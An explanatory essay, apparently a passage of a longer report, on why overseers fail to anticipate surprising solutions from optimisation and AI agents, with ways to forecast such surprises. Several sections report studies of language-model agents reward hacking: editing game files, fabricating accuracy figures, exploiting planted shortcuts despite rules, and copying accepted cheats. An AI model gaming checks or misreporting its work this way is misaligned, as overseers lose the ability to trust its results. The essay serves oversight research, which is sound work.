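AI systems trained on human writing have another reason to arrive at the same ideas as people. The AI Scientist, a language-model system that writes whole research papers, proposed using a measure of compression to study why some neural networks suddenly start to generalise. Months later, researchers working independently published effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better experiments. Jeff Clune, who worked on the system, suggests that both had drawn on the same existing knowledge.

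These resemblances are probably much more common than the two collections make them look. They also suggest that overseers could foresee more strategies by asking people from neighbouring fields. A biologist might well have predicted the parasites. The physics cases are less encouraging, because nobody had connected Mandel's technique with this kind of entanglement before, and Krenn needed days to recognise it even though he had the answer in front of him and could discuss it with Zeilinger, a future Nobel laureate.

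### Wrong about the answer, the method or the date

People who say a result surprised them may mean they thought it was impossible, expected a different method, or expected it years later. Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes includes all three kinds of surprise.

| Search | What people expected | What happened | What they were wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaits for a six-legged robot | No gait could keep all six feet off the ground | The robot turned over and walked on its elbows | The answer |
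| Digital organisms following a trail of food | They would overshoot the end by a step, since they couldn't sense it | One evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end | The answer |
| Rules for routing a signal | A set of rules that small had to contain an error | It was correct in every possible case | The answer |
| Robots that drive towards a light | Perhaps the textbook steering method | Many spun towards the light, and some reversed | The method |
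| Tierra | Years of adjustments before anything interesting evolved | Complex ecologies in the first run that didn't crash | The date |

The light-seeking robots come closest to a proper test, because Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici asked at the outset whether evolution would find a particular known design. In that design, the left light sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left wheel, which steers the robot towards the light. Evolution instead produced robots that spin, which looks wasteful but still worked at high speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its course in time. Spinning also coped better with differences between individual robots, and it was easier to find because a huge range of settings produces it, while only a narrow range produces the textbook behaviour. Trying random settings beforehand would have revealed this, but apparently nobody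 thought to do so.

In the 1990s, before running an evolutionary search, Peter Bentley asked professional designers whether it could design something useful. They said that was impossible, even for an object as simple as a table. Bentley rewarded designs for having a flat top, staying upright under a load and being light enough to carry. The search produced several kinds of table, including the usual four-legged one. Someone built one of them, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. The designers were wrong about whether the search could design a useful table, although at least one of its designs was familiar.

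None of these accounts includes a dated forecast with a probability. We know what the experimenters expected mostly because they said so afterwards.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians keep better records of their expectations than engineers do. A published conjecture is a dated record of something that somebody believed or at least found plausible. Mathematicians can also say exactly how good the best known answer was before a search improved on it.

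FunSearch, an early success from Google DeepMind, worked on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. On a three-by-three grid, with lines that wrap around at the edges, the answer is four. In higher dimensions there are far too many possible sets to check, so FunSearch had a language model write short programs that gave every point a priority. Other code built a set from those priorities and checked that it was valid. The programs that produced the largest sets were the starting point for the next attempts.

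Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected it to work so well. The language model was simple and had little information about the problem, and nobody was sure that the best sets had short descriptions. The surprise was mainly about the method, since mathematicians already thought larger sets might exist.

Because the answers were programs, people could read them. The team noticed that some good programs treated coordinates alike if their positions were a multiple of four apart, which suggested a symmetry in the sets themselves. When the researchers limited FunSearch to sets with that symmetry, it soon found much larger ones, which gave the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of the largest cap sets. AlphaEvolve, the coding agent that found the new way of multiplying matrices, works similarly, so experts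 can also study its results as code.

Dharna and colleagues report that, since FunSearch, AI-assisted work has resolved longstanding conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI has solved some important open problems on its own. Anyone can check whether such an answer contradicted the published conjecture. It is much harder to tell whether the method or the date was a surprise, because a conjecture rarely comes with a forecast of how or when somebody will settle it.

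## Solutions that meet the measure and miss the intention

A search that disproves a conjecture gives mathematicians what they asked for, but most overseers have to use a score that only approximates what they want. A loophole solution scores well without doing what the overseer intended. AI researchers also call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues suspect that this is the most common way evolutionary searches surprise people.

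Loophole solutions surprise overseers because they rely on a reading of the task that the overseers didn't foresee, whereas AlphaGo's move 37 and the extra ring in the gravitational-wave detector were unexpected ways to reach a goal the overseers wanted. Someone who wants a robot to jump could list every known way of jumping and still not foresee a very tall robot that stands still, because standing still isn't a way of jumping. To foresee that robot, they would have to ask what else the measure rewards.

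### A weak test, a rollover and an unwritten rule

Weak tests are one cause of the gap between score and intention. GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software by changing the code and favouring versions that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests were too weak probably because whoever wrote them had human programmers in mind. Also checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught the problem.

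In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to write software that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the search, so he suspected the simulator. It stored forces as numbers of limited size, which rolled over to zero when they grew too large. A counter with 16 binary digits, for example, can hold at most 65,535, so it would record a force of 65,536 as 0. Feldt's measure was reasonable, but the simulator calculated it wrongly, so when the software braked violently, the simulator recorded no force on the plane, the cable or the pilot.

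Marc Schoenauer used a search to work out the layers of rock under a site from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each layout by a standard criterion in geology. The search found layouts with very high scores without exploiting a bug or a weak test. But an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them, because they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. Every geologist knew that the ground doesn't look like that, so nobody had thought to make the score rule out such layouts.

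### Two ways to measure a jump

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to walk, he scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement. Instead the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, which moved them quickly for a moment. Some added a somersault to go further.

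Peter Krcah later built on this work and tried to evolve creatures that jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But some runs produced a tall tower that never moved, which scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. To his surprise, some creatures in the next experiments were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well as before. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top, like a head. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, up into the air.

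Some rough arithmetic shows why each measure failed. The jumper's size comes from Krcah's experiment, and the other two are invented. The last column gives a stricter measure, the greatest height reached by whichever block is lowest at that moment.

| Creature | Centre of gravity | Block that started lowest | Whichever block is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | about 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
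| 60 cm tower that stands still | about 30 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 70 cm pole that somersaults | about 60 cm | up to 70 cm | close to 0 cm |

The stricter measure rewards only the real jump, but it would still depend on the simulator being accurate. When Sims evolved jumping creatures, some knocked two corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered a simulator error and threw them into the air. Their whole bodies left the ground, so even the strictest measure in the table would have given them a high score.

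### Blocking one loophole at a time

Krcah blocked one loophole and the search found another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that overseers should expect this. Suppose that a search prefers strategy X, which the overseer dislikes. The overseer adds a penalty P that is meant to cover X and everything like it. The search now looks for the strategy x with the highest value of

U(x) − P(x),

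where U is the original score. The winner may be X′, a close relative of X that lies just outside the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that X′ may be just as dangerous as X. The reason is that X was probably popular with the search because it scored well, and a patch that forbids X does nothing to the feature that earned the score. Krcah's tower scored well because height was cheap, and height was still cheap after he changed the measure.

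*Nearest unblocked strategy* lists three preconditions for the argument. The search has to choose strategies by their consequences, so that a strategy similar to a forbidden one can succeed for the same reason. The domain has to be rich enough that nobody can be sure of having described all the similar strategies. And the overseer must be unable to say exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because no other square plays the same role. But if someone tells an AI to make people happy and then forbids it to give them heroin, it can probably find another drug or trick that has much the same effect.

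Many patches do hold, though. Sims gave the creatures time to settle before he started measuring their speed, so they gained nothing from falling over. In another experiment, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous, but edible and poisonous items always alternated. The best networks ignored the food and simply reversed whatever had happened last time. The researchers randomised the order, and the problem went away. GenProg also found ways round tests other than the sorting one. One version deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every program got a perfect score. In all the GenProg cases, better scoring or a ban on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs.

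Other patches failed at least once. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. His third patch, which worked, tracked how fast each line of descent copied in the main environment and removed any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

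William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the search produced a result that broke a different law of physics, and they gave up.

The patches that worked mostly removed the source of the unearned score or measured the intended result instead of a proxy. Ofria's first two patches changed a test that the organisms could recognise or get past, while his third measured what he cared about. This pattern comes from a handful of stories and is easier to see afterwards than in advance. Each success also shows only that a patch worked against one search of limited power. If the argument is right, the problem will return when a more capable system can reach strategies that the old one couldn't.

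Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching. They took 32 real sets of rules, such as the conditions on airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model wrote plans for someone living under these rules, a simulator scored the outcomes, and the model was trained on those scores with reinforcement learning. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. After each round, the system turned every successful loophole into a written ban, and later plans that broke a ban scored zero. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that institutions had closed. A model that was also shown a growing list of bans, but was not trained on its scores, found 43%.

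Five of these simulations ran for 100 rounds, and new loopholes kept appearing to the end. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, the model kept the same underlying trick and reworded its plans to comply with the bans. Many bans described how a plan looked and did not prohibit its mechanism. But the best scores came early, so the bans may have made later loopholes less profitable. A language model wrote the bans, and an experienced regulator might have written better ones. Another language model judged whether two loopholes were the same, though it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that patching can continue for a long time without closing every loophole, at least when the patches are superficial.

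### How often AI agents take loopholes

Krcah's creatures were selected only by a score, but an overseer can also explain the intention to a language-model agent in its instructions. Researchers have measured how often such agents exploit loopholes anyway.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) gave models a game and let them edit its files. How often they edited files instead of making legitimate moves depended heavily on the prompt. OpenAI's o1 never edited a file under the plainest prompt, but did so in 63% of its actions under a prompt labelled "creative".

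Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data or searching through logs, and planted no loopholes. One job was to build a program that makes predictions and report its accuracy. The checker tested only whether the program file existed and whether the report contained three numbers. One model read the checker, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file, much as GenProg had produced an empty list.

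Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, did plant loopholes. In one of their tasks, agents had to predict a quantity y for records from various sources, such as different devices. The researchers generated it as

y = β·x + b + noise,

where x is the list of measurements in a record, β holds the weight of each measurement and b is a fixed amount that differs from source to source. An honest method can learn β but can't work out b for a source it has never seen. The public test, however, used the same sources as the training data, so an agent could look up b and get an excellent score. On a hidden test with new sources, the lookup was useless.

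*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a loophole that Gui did not expect. Gui was collecting hard programming tasks to train agents and read through their attempts, expecting mistakes in reasoning, but found that many agents had also searched for a copy of the finished answer. Gui then tested nine models on 20 hard tasks in a sealed environment that contained no answers. At least one model searched for answers in 18 of the tasks, though some of what Gui counted as searching, such as looking through installed software, may have been ordinary work.

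| Study | Task | How often | Had the researchers listed the loophole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winning at All Cost* | A game with editable files | o3-mini 37.1%, R1 27.5%, o1 17.5% of actions | Yes |
| Thaman | Multi-step data and programming jobs | DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%, o3 11.8%, GPT-4o 0.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 0% | Six broad kinds |
| Prasad and colleagues | Prediction from tables of data | Claude Opus 4.6 76.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.2%, GPT-5.4 50.0%, Kimi K2.5 20.8% of runs | Yes, they planted it |
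| Gui | Repairs to large software projects | Nearly every model tried, but not Claude Opus 4.8 | No |

These rates can't be compared directly, because the studies count different things. Even a single model's rate varies widely between sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 used no loopholes in Thaman's standard tasks, but *SpecBench* (2026) reports a rate of 84.0% for it on a set of tasks called Kernel-Bench. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate there, at 70.5%. *SpecBench* also reports that the gap between the measured score and real performance grew as agents had more steps. An overseer could have predicted little about a model's behavior on one kind of task from its record on another.

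Models also exploit loopholes outside programming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every model they tested exploited loopholes at a noticeable rate in most of the settings. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate substantially.

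Most of these researchers knew in advance which loopholes to look for, so their rates measure how often an agent does something the overseer has already imagined and are only limited evidence about foresight. Thaman notes that the true rates may be higher, since the automatic checks could miss new kinds of exploit. Liu and colleagues also ran 40 simulations with invented rules and planted loopholes. About a third of the distinct strategies the model found matched none of the planted loopholes, which gives a rough estimate of how much designers miss. Some of those strategies probably wouldn't work, since a language model rated the plans in these simulations only about 2 out of 4 for feasibility on average.

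Overseers have also failed to foresee much larger departures from what they intended. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which a large group of OpenAI's agents under evaluation acted in ways the company had not planned for.

Agents sometimes exploit a loophole even when overseers have foreseen and forbidden it. In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against relying on shortcuts of this sort, and the average rate of loophole use fell by only 6.2 percentage points, to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the loophole slightly more often. Agents that took the loophole despite the rule disobeyed an instruction, whereas those without the rule arguably did what they were told, since their prompt only asked for a high score. Most of the agents also named the shortcut or questioned the method in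 the large majority of the runs where they used it.

The researchers were also wrong about how well a remedy would work. In a small early trial on other data, telling agents to log their experiments had stopped the cheating. In the main study, agents that also had to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it used the loophole in 56.3% of runs, compared with 55.6% for agents that did not.

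### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Those studies tested agents one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined what happens when agents can see each other's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. Vaid therefore knew which behaviour to look for, and wrote down a predicted range for each result before running the experiment.

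Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read the sentence. The sentence simply described how the system worked, and few overseers would have hesitated to include it.

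When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. When Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

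Some results were more reassuring. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating sharply if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no label on the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

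Vaid suggests that agents read the label "accepted" as permission. They may also have copied the cheat because it showed them the only kind of code that passes. Both explanations are probably partly right, since agents copied the same cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% rate is not a reliable estimate for other settings. But an overseer who had tested this model working alone, where it cheated 7% of the time, would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

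### Would a careful overseer have avoided them?

One could object that these tasks are all badly specified and that a careful overseer would write better ones. This is clearly true of some of them. The sorting test needed one more line, and someone could have shuffled the food and the poison from the start.

Many of the people involved were careful. Krcah had just seen one loophole when he wrote the measure that allowed the next. The physicists had thoroughly checked their energy model before they handed it over, and Schoenauer's score was standard in his field. Each mistake looks obvious now partly because we read about the loophole and the measure together.

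Professional test designers make such mistakes as well, so it seems unreasonable to blame the mistakes on carelessness. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor and ran it on ten widely used tests of AI agents. It found 219 flaws and could exploit all ten tests, getting nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) assessed the quality of 50 programming tasks used to train AI systems and judged that 38 should be kept, 11 repaired and 1 dropped.

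Results from the same auditor also support a better version of the reply, that overseers can find many loopholes beforehand if they search for them as hard as an agent would. Wang and colleagues alternated between attacking the tests and patching them. Within three rounds, this cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10% on four tests with sound basic designs, and to zero on two of those four. On most of the other tests, patches stopped the original exploit, but the auditor soon found another because the underlying design was at fault. In the evolutionary cases too, the patches that lasted dealt with the cause.

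Stricter specifications can also exclude solutions that the overseer would have liked. The six-legged robot that turned over and walked on its elbows met its measure in a way nobody intended, and the researchers were delighted. A requirement that robots stay upright would have ruled out this solution. Whether such behaviour is a loophole or a discovery depends on what the overseer wanted, and overseers sometimes learn what they wanted only when they see the result.

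Careful wording is also not enough when the score still rewards the loophole. Prasad and colleagues and Vaid each foresaw a loophole and forbade it in plain language, but many agents used it anyway. Changing the environment seems to work better than adding a rule. Thaman restricted which files the agents could reach, verified each step and made the checker stricter. The average rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But the standard version of each task may understate how readily models use exploits, since exploits became more common for all 13 models when the tasks were harder to complete honestly. Thaman expects this kind of protection to become less effective as models learn to find subtler exploits, unless test designers keep improving the tests too.

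## What predicts that a solution will surprise its overseers

Test designers can't keep improving every test, and overseers can't examine every plan with equal care. Both could use their time better if they knew in advance which searches were likely to surprise them. Chess is a good place to look for predictors of surprise, because players mark the moves they admire and an engine can rate any move after a short or long search.

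### Moves that people call brilliant

Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 8,574 games from the most popular studies on Lichess, a chess website whose users annotate games. Users had marked 820 moves as brilliant, with two exclamation points, and 1,637 as good, and had left other non-negative comments on 4,518. Zaidi and Guerzhoy trained a neural network to tell the brilliant moves from the rest.

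The researchers analysed each position with Leela and with a version of Maia, the model of human play, that imitates players rated around 1900. Each engine ran five searches, of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 positions. They computed 3,980 numbers from these ten searches, such as the estimated chance of winning and the number of continuations the engine considered at each depth. The network classified 79% of moves correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

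A simpler model that used only the estimated winning chances from the largest searches reached 61%, so people don't call a move brilliant just because it is strong. Adding the estimates from smaller searches raised this to 68%. Brilliant moves tended to look poor after a search of 10 positions and excellent after a search of many more.

Zaidi and Guerzhoy tested this directly by replacing Maia's estimate after each move with the lowest possible value and leaving everything else unchanged. The network's brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.026 on average. A move therefore scores higher for brilliance when a weaker engine underrates it, but the effect is small for such a drastic change.

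The 79% figure would also mislead anyone who wanted to use the network as an alarm for surprising moves. The network caught 71% of the brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. If one move in 100 were brilliant, then among 10,000 moves it would flag 71 brilliant ones and 1,485 ordinary ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

Brilliance is only a proxy for surprise. Users mark moves after seeing what they led to, and they reserve exclamation points for moves they admire. They may therefore mark a sacrifice they saw coming and leave an unexpected but dull retreat unmarked.

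### How deep the engine has to look

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, needed a score for how counter-intuitive a puzzle's solution is, so that they could train a program to invent such puzzles. They relied mainly on the critical depth, which is the search depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it will eventually settle on. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write the score out in full:

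score = 0.8 · d/50 − 0.1 · v/9,

where d is the critical depth, up to 50, and v is the value of any piece the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A solution counts as counter-intuitive if its score is above 0.1. A move that captures nothing qualifies from depth 7, because 0.8 × 7/50 = 0.112. A move that takes a queen qualifies only from depth 13, presumably because people look at such captures first.

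Feng and colleagues chose the weights using 84 hand-picked positions and tested the result on 41 others. They measured how well each formula ranked the counter-intuitive positions above the rest, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one a little over 0.5. Their formula scored 0.74, and so did critical depth alone. The difference between Stockfish's shallow and deep evaluations of the best move did no better than chance. The useful information was apparently when the engine found the move, not how much its evaluation changed. The samples are small, and 0.74 is probably a little too high because the researchers used the test positions to choose between formulas.

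The formula has had some success on larger samples. Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score correlated at 0.34 with the puzzles' difficulty ratings and hardly at all with their popularity. Eight strong players also rated 40 puzzles for counter-intuitiveness from 0 to 3, and the average ratings for the four sources of puzzles ranged from 1.70 to 2.12. But all 40 puzzles had passed the formula's threshold, so the ratings can't show whether the threshold separates surprising solutions from obvious ones.

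Experts also differ in which puzzles they find striking. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, sent a booklet of the program's best puzzles to three well-known chess authors, who rarely agreed on which were most compelling. In the only puzzle that impressed all three, White gives up both active rooks so that a badly placed queen can reach the corner and join the attack.

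A weak engine is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. Stockfish matched club players' moves less often at depth 5 than at depth 1, so a shallow search doesn't become steadily more or less human as it deepens. The score can also be exploited. When Feng and colleagues trained their program to maximise it, the program sometimes made positions harder for engines in ways that don't interest people, for example by letting the defender give a series of pointless checks.

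Even so, critical depth is one of the few measures of surprise that an overseer could use outside chess, because it doesn't require a record of human decisions, which most overseers lack. Feng and colleagues suggest applying it to Go and to automated theorem proving. An overseer could run any search on a small budget, then on larger ones, and note the smallest budget at which the final plan appears. If that budget is very small, a person might well have thought of the plan.

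### How selection leads away from human habits

More search finds deeper solutions and also selects more strongly among the candidates. In a simple case, we can calculate how far this selection moves the result from what people would choose.

Suppose that a program draws n plans independently from the base distribution, meaning the probabilities with which people would choose each plan, and returns the one with the highest score. We can compare its choices with a single draw as follows:

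1. Rank all plans by score and give each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale.
2. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ.
3. The program is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to return a plan near u.
4. Take the logarithm of that ratio and average it over the plans the program returns. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the result is

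ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For n = 100 it is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, or 5.2 bits. For n = 10,000 it is 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.21, or 11.8 bits. The program is therefore roughly 37 times as likely as a single draw to produce the plan it returns when n = 100, and roughly 3,700 times as likely when n = 10,000.

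Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper limit, though many papers had used it as if it were exact. The derivation above assumes that no single plan takes up a noticeable stretch of the scale, and this assumption can be badly wrong. If there are only two plans and people choose each half the time, then as n grows the program soon returns the better one almost every time. The divergence levels off at 1 bit, while the value given by the formula keeps growing.

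Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no plan has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100, the error stays below 0.1 if no plan has a probability above about 1 in 200,000. With n = 10,000, the limit is about 1 in 2 billion. The exact text of a long document or computer program can easily be that improbable, but a chess move usually isn't.

When one plan is clearly the best, the divergence levels off at that plan's surprisal. If 40% of players would choose the best move, the program's divergence from human play cannot exceed log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.3 bits, however much it searches. This may help explain why the strongest engines matched human moves more often than weak ones did. Extra search produces surprises only where people seldom choose the best strategies.

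The divergence measures how strongly the program selects, not how strange its choices look. The formula gives the same number even when the score rewards plans people already like and the program returns very conventional ones. A simpler limit may be more useful to an overseer. If a kind of plan has probability p in a single draw, the chance that the best of n draws is of that kind is at most n × p. A program that picks the best of 100 drafts therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per job of returning a one-in-a-million kind of plan.

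Larger searches may not be worth the added uncertainty. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw with a probability of at most n/(n + 1). Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 raises this limit from 99.0% to 99.99%, while the divergence more than doubles. The larger search's winning plans could still be better by a wider margin, which this probability does not measure.

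All of these limits depend on the drafts being independent and coming from the human distribution. An evolutionary algorithm meets neither condition, because it breeds new candidates from the best old ones. Thompson's circuit came from about 250,000 tests, but few of the designs tested were independent draws from any distribution, so n × p would not have helped predict the final design. A language model that writes 100 separate answers fits the formula much better than an agent that spends a day revising one.

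### Estimating what a search has not yet returned

An overseer rarely knows the base distribution, but may have a record of what the search has returned so far. The Good–Turing estimate turns such a record into the probability that the next run will produce something new:

P(new) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of runs and f₁ is the number of strategies that have come up exactly once. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it during their wartime work on the Enigma cipher, a story that The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tells.

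Suppose a program has planned 200 deliveries and its plans fall into 14 kinds, five of which have come up only once. The estimated chance that the next plan will be of a new kind is 5/200, or 2.5%. Five of the 200 plans are of a kind not found among the other 199, and the next plan should be new about as often. The estimate depends on how finely the overseer sorts the plans. If every exact route counts as a separate kind, nearly all 200 plans may be the only one of their kind, and the estimate will be close to 100%.

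Software testers use the estimate with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to other software to try to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to sampling a rainforest, where ecologists use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many are still missing. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images, and treated each path through the program's code as a species.

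| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

After 12 hours, the tester could expect a new path about every minute and a half, and after 24 hours, about every 15 minutes. The fuzzer had not crashed the library. An input that reveals a new kind of crash also counts as a new species, so the estimated chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an unknown flaw the tools can detect. This limit applies only to inputs this fuzzer could generate, so a different fuzzer might still find a flaw quickly.

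A related formula estimates the total number of species from those seen once and those seen twice. At 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 70 had come up twice, so the estimated total was about

4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70) ≈ 6,370.

After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the early one was about 18% too high, which is still impressive for an estimate that required no knowledge of the program's code.

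When overseers estimate how likely the next plan is to surprise them, they should count an unfamiliar plan with 50 unfamiliar steps as one surprise. An example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows why. One way to estimate the chance that a program's next test will reach new code is to divide the number of pieces of code seen exactly once by the number of tests. In the example, the hundredth test of an imaginary program enters a part of the code that earlier tests had missed. It touches about a thousand new pieces at once, so the number seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain anything seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth.

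### Why old records fail when the search improves

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next run comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A search that learns from its own results breaks this assumption. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds further inputs from them, so each discovery can make others easier.

Ten minutes into Böhme's test, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's statements. The forecast for five minutes later, based on rarely seen statements, was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts were accurate to within a percentage point, so a tester could have come to trust the method shortly before it failed. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates of residual risk are systematically and substantially too low for greybox fuzzers. An engineer who relied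 on them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. They propose estimates that correct for the fuzzer's learning.

That correction applies to a search that improves gradually while someone watches it. Replacing the search with a stronger one is a harder problem, as an invented example shows. A planning program writes one draft per job and returns it. On average, one draft in 1,000 comes from a family of unusual plans, each very rare on its own. After 1,000 jobs, about one such plan will have appeared, and the Good–Turing estimate will be close to the true 0.1%.

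The company then upgrades the program so that it writes 100 drafts and returns the best. Suppose that the unusual plans score higher than all the others. The program now returns one whenever at least one of the 100 drafts belongs to the family, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

With 10,000 drafts, the program would return one of the rare plans on practically every job. The old estimate was right for the old program but too low by a factor of 95 for the first upgrade. More records from the old program would not have helped much, because the estimate uses only how often the rare plans appeared, and the overseer needed to know how well they scored. The overseer should therefore restart the count after any upgrade to the search.

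### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Companies that release language models have a similar problem, since they test a model on thousands of requests before the public sends it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to predict the worst responses from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Unlike Good and Turing, they start from a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

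For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model responds in this way. A request that the model nearly always refuses may still have a p of one in a million, so even a test without a single failure contains information. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to rarer requests.

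Extending the line means assuming that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a p of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a p of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

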